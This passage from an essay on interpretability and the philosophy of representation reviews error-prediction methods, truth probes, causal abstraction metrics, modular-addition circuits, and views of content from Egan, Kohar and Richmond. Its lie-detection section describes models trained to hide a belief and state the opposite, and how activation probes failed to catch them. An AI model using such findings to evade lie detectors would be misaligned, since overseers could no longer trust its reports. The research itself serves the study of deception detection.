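3. They count how often the model now answers "Japan". The more often it does, the more likely they judge the original answer to be right.

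The idea is that a model using its normal method will have stored the answer in the normal place. If $V$ is the variable, $B$ everything else in the activations and $Y$ the answer, the method estimates

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

by averaging over the other prompts.

One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Another was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

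| Task and change to the prompt | Confidence (best version) | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Which name occurs only once? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? New worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
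| Multiple-choice exam, extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

On unchanged prompts, the last-token probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. For prices, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A new currency sign reduced the probe's score to 0.627, so a researcher who tested only familiar prompts would have chosen the less reliable signal. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and its average score was 13.84% above earlier baselines.

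In the country task, the model was 89% accurate when the worked examples in the prompt were about cities in Vietnam and 72% accurate when they were about Suriname. As accuracy dropped, the score for one version of confidence fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Part of this advantage comes from the method rather than the choice of variable. The two probe columns are a fairer comparison because they differ only in where the probe reads. Reading the causal variable improved results by 0.06 to 0.20 in the first three rows, but made almost no difference in the last two, where the causal variable is located at the last token.

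A variable can also pass interchange interventions but predict the model's mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues found this for some early-layer states, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest using error prediction to choose between candidates that do equally well under intervention. Error prediction could also be another test of the carry variable in Llama's addition. If that variable is a parasite, it should often have the right value even when the model gets the sum wrong, so it should predict errors poorly.

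### Probes for truth

A probe for truth has to work on statements of every kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probing method that had seemed to work across topics. They rebuilt it for LLaMA-30b and trained the probes on simple statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

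A probe that detected nothing relevant would score about 50%. These probes scored lower, so they were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones, such as whether the earth and the sun are related in the way the words describe, ignoring any negation.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. A simplified version shows how this works. Let $t$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the relevant part of the activations is $t\,g + t\,p\,q$, where $g$ and $q$ are perpendicular vectors. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $g + q$. On a negated statement it reads

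$$t\,(g - q)\cdot(g + q) = t\,\big(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2\big)$$

which has the wrong sign whenever $q$ is longer than $g$. Training on both kinds of statement lets a researcher separate the two vectors. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) found that the balance between the general truth direction and the one that reverses under negation changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance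 related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negations. The shares for the reversing and general directions correspond roughly to $\lVert q \rVert^2$ and $\lVert g \rVert^2$ respectively, so the formula predicts this pattern.

This doesn't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers of LLaMA-30b (52, 56 and the last of 60). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. LLaMA-30b is an old model, which may be part of the explanation.

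Even a probe that handles negation may fail on other kinds of input. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on them reached 0.82, but a probe trained on the same task with two cities reached only 0.57. The information was therefore present, but in a direction the second probe had not learned. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that truth probes performed worse after superficial rewording, across several datasets and models.

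In lie detection, a model that follows an instruction to answer truthfully gives an answer that is both true and prescribed, so a probe trained on such cases might detect either property. If the instruction changes to "answer falsely", a probe for the prescribed answer will score below chance on truth, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that the choice of training data also affects older probes, and that one trained on bare factual statements can do poorly in a chat format.

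A stricter test uses models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) made 13 such models and checked their beliefs using their written reasoning and other tasks. It compared two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's reasoning. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge stayed at 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because the study had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

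These failures are evidence against the claim that a particular probe detects truth on every kind of input, but the models might still represent truth along a different direction, in a non-linear code or at another layer.

Sparse autoencoders haven't solved the problem of generalising to new inputs, and Google DeepMind got disappointing results when it tried probes based on them on unfamiliar data. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector also varied greatly between inputs, and that some vectors became unreliable after reasonable changes to the prompt. An average effect on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses everywhere.

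### Systems with a known mechanism

When a prediction about a language model fails, researchers often can't tell whether the explanation or the test was wrong. They can find out more by testing their methods on systems they already understand, such as transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights.

Benchmarks for interpretability methods do not always provide this kind of check. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on properties such as how accurately they reconstruct activations. RAVEL, the source of the country task above, measures how cleanly an intervention changes one attribute without changing others. A method could do well on both and still recover the wrong mechanism, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

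Their own benchmark consists of ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a Tracr transformer and the MOS 6502 processor. They wrote invalid explanations for each system and compared more than 30 metrics, including output error, probe accuracy and similarity of representations. Only some of the causal metrics, and none of the others, reliably separated the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

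The most successful metric was one they introduced, the causal abstraction error. It sets variables of the explanation to random values, makes a matching change in the system, and measures the average difference between the results:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\text{explanation's result},\ \tau(\text{system's result})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ maps the system's state to the explanation's variables and $D$ measures the difference. The full version also tests faithfulness by scrambling the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts don't matter.

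Méloux and colleagues tried the causal metrics on six small examples, each with a different error:

| Error in the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without faithfulness test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the output | missed | missed | detected |
| Omits a backup route | missed | missed | detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | missed | detected | detected |
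| Adds a causal link that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
| Is wrong only about a state that never occurs naturally | detected | detected | detected |
| Omits a real causal link | missed | detected | detected |

In the example with a backup route, the output is 1 if $m$ is 1 or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, but the explanation mentions only $m$. The omission becomes apparent only when someone changes $a$ or $b$ separately, as the faithfulness test does. Redundant circuits in a language model could go undetected in the same way.

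Interchange interventions can miss an error in an intermediate variable. For example, a system might compute $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$, so both give $z = 2x + 3$. An interchange intervention replaces $m$ with its value from a run on another input $x'$. That value is $2x'$ in the system and $3x'$ in the explanation, so both output $2x' + 3$ and still agree. Setting $m$ to 6 in both exposes the difference, because the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. One could argue that the explanation just measures $m$ in different units. Whether it is wrong then depends on whether it is meant to give the actual value of $m$.

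The last two rows of the table are surprising. Interchange interventions normally swap in values from real runs, so they should miss an error about a state that never occurs and detect a missing link from the swapped variable to the output. Their exact tally therefore probably depends on details of the study's implementation, such as the added noise.

The benchmark also gives less evidence for the faithfulness test than one might expect from ten systems, because only two of them, the logic circuit and a network of genes, have any parts that the explanation leaves out.

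About 30 random interventions were usually enough to detect an invalid explanation, but rare errors took more. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and paired them with an explanation that fails only when the first item is the smallest. With $\ell$ items in random order, the explanation fails with probability $1/\ell$, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to $\ell$. If an explanation fails on a share $p$ of cases, a researcher needs about $3/p$ random cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, regardless of the network's size. For an error that affects one prompt in 10,000, that is about 30,000 prompts.

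### Checking an interpretation step by step

An explanation of a whole network has to describe the network's intermediate steps correctly as well as its output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out four axioms for such explanations. It divides the network and the program proposed to explain it into the same number of steps. One function, $\alpha$, translates activations into the program's symbols, and another, $\gamma$, translates symbols back into activations.

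| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program from the start up to step $i$ | The network's state after step $i$, translated by $\alpha$ |
| Component equivalence | Only step $i$ of the program, starting from the network's own state | The same |
| Prefix replaceability | The program up to step $i$, then the rest of the network | The network's usual output |
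| Component replaceability | The network, with only step $i$ replaced by the program's | The network's usual output |

An interpretation satisfies an axiom with error $\epsilon$ if the match fails on at most that share of inputs. For example, prefix equivalence requires

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(\text{network's state after step } i) = \text{program's state after step } i\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

for every $i$. The axioms about prefixes matter because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every component looks accurate, but the complete program can fail on half of all inputs.

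Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula joins ten clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", with up to five variables. According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true or false to the variables, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

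To check the step with the 34 neurons, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on a formula and use $\alpha$ to turn its activations into 34 yes-or-no values, with "yes" for any neuron above 0.5.
2. They run the program on the same formula and compare its 34 values with the network's. This tests prefix equivalence.
3. They use $\gamma$ to put the program's values into the network, setting each "yes" neuron to 2 and every other neuron to 0.
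4. They let the network finish and see whether its answer has changed. This tests prefix replaceability.

They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on a list makes the formula true. The more detailed one uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also include assignments that lower the neuron's activity.

| Description of the neurons | Error in the neurons' states | Error in the final answer |
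|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description preserves the model's answers better but describes its internal state much worse, so a researcher who looked only at the output would have preferred it. The low error in the final answer also depends on setting the active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the answer changed on about 13% of formulas with the simple lists and 25% with the decision trees. The replacement therefore works partly because it gives later steps a clearer signal than the program's unamplified values would.

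Palumbo and colleagues also checked a well-known interpretation of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The interpretation matched perfectly on their test inputs when they treated two intermediate values as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, one of the steps never matched. Passing the axioms therefore depends on how finely the researcher compares intermediate values. It also depends on the chosen distribution of inputs, so a perfect score on formulas with ten clauses doesn't show what would happen with eleven.

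### From known systems to large models

Failure on a known system is strong evidence against a method. If a test accepts a wrong explanation of three variables in a chain, researchers have little reason to trust it on a language model with billions of parameters. Success is weaker evidence in its favour, because known systems are easier in important ways.

In Méloux and colleagues' benchmark, the researchers supplied the correct alignment between the system and its explanation. In a language model they would have to search for one, and they could choose a contrived alignment that still passes the causal abstraction error test. Compiled transformers also carry out one program that somebody wrote, whereas a trained model may combine several partial methods. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and, despite having full access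 to it, failed to recover a meaningful account of how it works.

Huang and colleagues' results are more relevant to large models because they predicted mistakes in a model whose mechanisms they only partly understood. For the multiple-choice exam, they could not explain how Llama solves algebra or law problems and used only a variable for the position of the chosen option. When they added a misleading option, counterfactual simulation still reached 0.810, although confidence did nearly as well at 0.770.

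Researchers can apply the same approach to any representational claim by stating in advance which new inputs it covers and what the model should do on them. If the predictions from a claim about subject number are all correct on 300 randomly chosen sentences of one kind, the claim's error rate on that kind of sentence is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This figure doesn't apply to other kinds of sentence, so a claim about all English sentences needs tests on many different constructions.

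## What does naming a content add to the causal account?

Suppose researchers have a causal account of how a network turns inputs into outputs, and it correctly predicts the effect of every intervention and what the network does on new inputs. It isn't obvious that they would learn anything more by adding that one of the network's states represents the number seven. Nobody understands a large language model this well, but researchers have come close with small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic).

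### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, with each number given as a single token. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

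According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds by rotating. A clock with 12 hours shows how this works for 7 + 8, which is 3 modulo 12:

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees.
2. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees.
3. The number at 90 degrees is 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If $w$ is the angle for one step, it can combine two numbers $a$ and $b$ with the identities

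$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 7 the stored values are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the sum.

On this clock, the answer 3 scores 1 and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the margin could be far smaller, so the network adds up scores from several circles with different step sizes. Suppose a second circle moves 150 degrees per step. On that circle, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Over both circles, 3 scores 2, and the next-highest score is 1, for the answers 1 and 5. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles.

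The evidence for this account is strong. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, carry almost everything the output depends on. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those directions in the MLP's activations halved the prediction loss. Removing only those directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

They also followed the five circles through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the circles. Over the next 8,000, it came to rely on the circles to get the training pairs right, but it still failed on other pairs. Its accuracy on other pairs improved only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded.

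### Three descriptions of one sum

A bare causal description of the clock network might go as follows. The token "7" produces the activations −0.87 and −0.5, and the token "8" produces −0.5 and −0.87. Later layers turn these into 0 and 1, which raise the score of the token "3" above all others. This description explains why the network produced "3" and predicts that it would produce "2" if an experimenter replaced the first two activations with those for "6".

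Describing the network in terms of content means saying that its states represent 7, 8 and their sum. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the algorithm this way, as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. Rotations combine in the same way as numbers modulo 12, so composing the rotations for 7 and 8 gives the rotation for 3. This explains why "3" is the right answer. It also lets us count an answer of "5" as a mistake about the sum.

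An enactivist could accept the whole causal description and add an account of the people around the network. These people chose the tokens and marked the answers, and training changed the weights until the network's outputs fitted their practice of arithmetic. In Varela's terms, "the state for 7" is acceptable shorthand for the chain of causes that starts with the token. On this account, an error is an output that people who do arithmetic would correct, which explains errors without assuming that any internal state is true or false.

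All three descriptions predict the same result for every intervention. The causal description alone gives no reason to call "5" an error, but a list of correct sums would supply one. Suppose the network answers "5" because the first two activations took the values they usually have after "9". The causal account already contains this fact. To explain where the mistake began, we could say that the network represented the first number as 9 and then added correctly, but this adds only the judgement that the activations should have had other values.

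Neither the causal description nor the description with content explains why training finds this method. Circular features can represent modular addition, but as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, that doesn't imply that training must discover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a causal explanation for two-layer networks. Different step sizes compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on their initial strength and phase alignment.

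*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the change from memorised facts to a circuit that connects them as a form of "principled understanding". Nanda and colleagues measured that change without using the term. The term adds a comparison with people, though Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that understanding in these models remains very different from ours.

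### Clock or pizza?

You can't tell which algorithm a network uses from its answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. All the networks were perfectly accurate, but they concluded that some used a new method, which they called "Pizza", instead of the rotation method, which they called "Clock".

The pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 7 and 8, at 210 and 240 degrees, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also sum to 3, the midpoint lies at 45 degrees, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The clock method must multiply activations, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily.

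The two methods give the candidate answers different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

With the clock method, the right answer scores 1 for both 7 + 8 and 11 + 4. With the pizza method, it scores 0.97 for 7 + 8 but only 0.26 for 11 + 4, because 11 and 4 are far apart on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. Numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, which doesn't identify a line. A network can cover these cases by using several circles.

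Zhong and colleagues took a network with constant attention and restricted it to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between the two input numbers, so they classified that network as a clock.

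That classification is now in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the disc expected of a pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They modelled each neuron's input as

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

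where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group of neurons can register only the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives the disc. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps the points separate, which gives a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. The clock's circle of summed angles can't arise at this stage in either case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice, and that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already described a more abstract procedure that both could share, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

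The networks still differ measurably in how their scores depend on distance, so part of the disagreement is about how much two algorithms must differ to count as distinct. Nanda and colleagues' ablations still show which directions the output depends on, whatever the earlier steps are, but the new results challenge their account of how the network computes those directions.

The correction also affects some claims about content more than others. The claim "these tokens stand for numbers and this output for their sum" is true whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but "this attention output represents the sum as an angle" may be false even if the network gets every answer right. In the terms of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an explanation can be faithful to a network's behaviour without matching its intermediate steps.

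### Egan: content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that scientific explanations of cognition don't depend on content. One of her examples is a physical system that adds. Mapping its states to numbers compactly describes how its causes are organised. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents, and sees little point in asking whether the states "really" represent them.

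In Egan's view, a complete theory of a capacity specifies the function the system computes, the algorithm and physical structures that compute it, and the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as which outside conditions normally accompany which internal states. Together these explain why the system succeeds. A scientist who adds that a state "represents an edge" is giving a gloss, an informal characterisation that serves some purpose, such as sorting the system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes.

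This also changes the debate about the frog, because Egan thinks the frog's state has no single true content. In her view, a scientist may say that the state means "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how it catches prey.

The modular addition network seems to fit Egan's account well. Its function is addition, its algorithm uses circles, and the relevant fact about its surroundings is that people use the token "7" for seven. Once we know this, saying that a state represents seven doesn't help us predict anything further.

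The same weights add modulo 12 under one reading and multiply modulo 13 under another, which is a difficulty for the claim that the network's function is addition. Let each token $t$ on the 12-hour clock stand for $2^t$ modulo 13. Then "7" stands for 11, "8" for 9 and "3" for 8. Given "7" and "8", the network outputs "3", which is the correct product because 11 × 9 is 99, or 8 modulo 13. The same holds for every other pair. *Troubles with mathematical contents* objects more generally that Egan's mathematical contents fail requirements that philosophers widely accept for theories of content, including determinacy.

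Egan could reply that people use this network to add, and that the theory already includes facts about the network's surroundings. This answers the question about the network, but it makes the function depend on how people read the tokens as well as on the network's causal organisation. Shagrir similarly suggests in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that computation and content are more closely connected than Egan allows.

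The example is also a problem for some of Egan's opponents. Williams and colleagues mention theories that base content on a structural match between internal activity and some outside domain. The circle matches addition modulo 12 and multiplication modulo 13 equally well, so such a theory needs a further criterion to decide which one the circle represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content.

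Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content helps explain the results of Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. They found cells that respond to a face's shape, such as its width and the height of the eyes, and others that respond to its appearance, such as skin texture. In their model, both kinds of cell compute the same function, multiplying 50 measurements of a face by the cell's own weights and adding up the results. Because the mathematics is the same, Heemskerk concludes that the scientists distinguish the cells by their content.

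One could object that two cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that only the features a cell responds to explain why it has those weights. This shows that the theory has to mention features of faces. But Egan's theories also include facts about which external features accompany which internal states, so the example doesn't show that the cells' activity has to be true or false of anything.

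Egan's critics also ask whether her position is stable. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin argue that if deflationary arguments like hers succeed, they give reason to think that some cognition has no content, a view Hutto and Myin already hold. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a matter of convenience. The modular addition network shows why one might worry, since researchers describe its weights in terms of waves partly because they know the task is addition. However, they then tested the ten directions by removing them, and the result didn't depend on what anyone took the directions to mean.

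### Kohar: content and mechanisms

Kohar (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of mechanistic explanation. Philosophers who favour such explanations usually test whether something is part of a phenomenon's mechanism by changing it to see whether the phenomenon changes, and by changing the phenomenon to see whether the supposed part changes. Kohar argues that on any viable analysis of content, content isn't relevant to the phenomenon in this way.

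The network that can be read as adding or multiplying supports this. Suppose two laboratories have identical copies of it, and one uses its copy to add hours while the other uses its copy to multiply. If content depends partly on use, the states in the two copies have different contents, but no intervention inside the copies could reveal the difference. The same is true if content depends partly on history, as the chance copy of Pythia-70m illustrated.

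Kohar's argument counts against treating content as another component of a mechanism, but content could still be used to say whether the mechanism's result is correct. A clock that is right in London is wrong in Tokyo, although all its gears are the same. We need to mention time zones to explain why the clock is wrong, though not to explain how its hands move.

Requiring a standard of correctness also doesn't establish what the content is. Harding's third criterion is that a state must be able to misrepresent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a condition that any good theory of content should meet, not as a way of determining content. An adder and a multiplier can both make mistakes, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them.

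### Richmond: representation as a way of modelling

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond asks what the concept of representation does for scientists, rather than what representation is. He argues that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who finds a computer on a beach can work out how it operates by treating its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations. Historians do something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. When they argue about which astronomical relationship a part represents, they are also arguing about how that part moves.

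On this account, describing a network's states as numbers is useful because researchers can use arithmetic to work out what causal structure to look for. The description succeeds if the resulting model is accurate. Richmond is therefore a realist about the causal structures that representational explanations describe, but he doesn't think these explanations need a definition of representation to succeed. He gives the example of ecologists, who can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees without defining "fish" or "tree".

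Richmond treats misrepresentation as a form of idealisation. A model of face recognition can ignore the mistakes people make because they are tired, just as a description of a crystal can ignore its flaws. Other mistakes, such as seeing faces in electrical sockets, are informative, and a good model should explain them. For example, when Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. A researcher who dismissed these errors as noise would have missed evidence about how the network adds.

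Richmond also suggests that the strategy is likely to be useful when the capacity concerns something outside the system, the system is complex, and it has no simple dynamics that would produce the same behaviour. Modular addition clearly meets the first condition. Watt's governor is a poor candidate because its equations are simple enough to use directly. Neuroscientists still disagree about the motor cortex. Some treat its neurons as tuned to features of the body and surroundings, while others model the whole population as a dynamical system that generates movements. Richmond thinks they should decide by comparing how accurate and predictive the models are.

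This is persuasive as an account of how researchers use the concept, and it explains why they keep using it even if Egan and Kohar are right. It isn't meant to determine what a state is really about. Richmond acknowledges that many domains can model the same system. A program that navigates as a mouse does could serve as a model of the mouse's hippocampus, but nobody would say the hippocampus represents the program.

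### Knowledge that no single state carries

The three descriptions of 7 + 8 assigned contents to particular states. Much work on sparse autoencoders has assumed that everything a model computes can be described this way. According to the strong feature hypothesis, every variable in a network's computation is a direction in activation space, and each direction has a meaning people can understand. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model.

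A program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has an exact role but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it would struggle to interpret it. A feature's role can also depend on the circuit it is part of, so one label may not fit it in every circuit.

Daniel Dennett raised a deeper problem by distinguishing explicit from tacit representation. A chess program might contain a state that spells out how knights move, but it also needs a process that applies the rule. If every such process needed its own explicit rule, the regress would never end, so a system has to act in accordance with some rule that none of its states spells out. A chess program that searches through continuations may also prefer one move to another without any state that records why.

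The modular addition network seems to have tacit knowledge of this kind. In the 12-hour version, the network has activations for 7 and for 8, but it needn't have a state that means "start again after 12". Numbers wrap around because a full turn of a circle ends where it began. A list of what each state represents would leave out the rule that makes the answers correct.

Tacit representation is harder to test than explicit representation, because an experimenter can't swap a rule that has no state of its own. It is also easy to attribute too freely, since one could say that a falling stone tacitly represents the law of gravity. The attribution is informative only if we also explain which parts together produce the behaviour and how the behaviour would change if those parts were different. For the clock network, one such prediction is that it would add modulo 10 if the numbers were spaced 36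 degrees apart and the rest of the network were changed to match.

### One agent, two analyses

Some explanations avoid assigning contents to states. In 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams analysed one simulated agent in two ways, as a system that processes information and as a dynamical system. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the agent's small neural network. Two circles fell towards the agent, one after the other, and it had to catch the second if it was smaller than the first and avoid it if it was larger. The agent's response to the second circle therefore had to depend on the size of a circle that was already gone.

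The informational analysis traced how information about the circles' sizes moved through the agent and was combined in its decision. The dynamical analysis described how the agent's state changed over time and which features of the geometry and timing of those changes led it to catch or avoid the second circle.

The two analyses fit together because the dynamics determine the information. If the first circle is equally likely to be small or large, there is no noise, and the two sizes leave the agent in different states that stay different until the second circle arrives, then the agent's state at that point carries one bit of information about the first circle's size. If the states merge before then, it carries none. The informational analysis shows when the size of the first circle is available, and the dynamical analysis shows what keeps it available and how it affects the agent's movement.

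Neither analysis needs content. Information here means statistical dependence, which Hutto and Myin accept. An observer could also say that the agent remembers the first circle, which might be a convenient summary of both analyses. The result also weakens the case for treating informational and dynamical explanations as rivals, at least for systems small enough to analyse completely.

### The standards of the four views

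The four views ask for different evidence before a researcher may say that a state represents something, and different results would count against the claim:

| View | Evidence required | What would refute the claim | What the view leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | The state carries the information, and interventions on it have the effects that a stated algorithm predicts | Interventions with the wrong effects; an equally good fit for an algorithm the network can't be using | Which content is correct when several fit the same causal role |
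| Function-based | A role in the system, and a history or purpose that makes some uses of the state correct | Evidence that training or design gave the state a different function, or none | Which content is correct when the history favours several equally |
| Operational | A stated procedure, its result and its assumptions | Failure to repeat the result; a false assumption | What different measurements have in common, unless researchers also propose a construct |
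| Enactive | A chain of causes within the system, and its interaction with its surroundings | A missing link in the chain; behaviour that the proposed interaction doesn't produce | How an internal state, as opposed to an action, could be mistaken |

Hutto and Myin would reject the claim that a network like this one literally represents something, so on their enactive view, the table gives the conditions for using "represents" as shorthand.

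A mistake in the training data shows how the views differ. The networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* learned from data in which some answers were deliberately wrong. Suppose the data for the 12-hour clock include "7 + 8 = 5", and the trained network answers "5" to that pair and gives the correct sum for all others. On the causal-role view, the algorithm that fits the network exactly is addition with one exception, so "5" is correct by that algorithm. On the function-based view, "5" is a success if the function comes from the feedback in training and a failure if it comes from the engineers' aim of building an adder. A researcher with the operational view would report that the answer matches the training data but not the correct sum. An enactivist would say it is wrong by the standards of people who do arithmetic.

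An experiment on the network can't settle which of these standards to apply, but it could show where the answer comes from. The researcher could read the angle from the circles and then ablate them. If the angle is still 90 degrees, and the network still answers "5" without the circles, it has probably memorised this pair separately. The claim that the circles represent the sum would then still hold, even though the network's answer isn't the sum.
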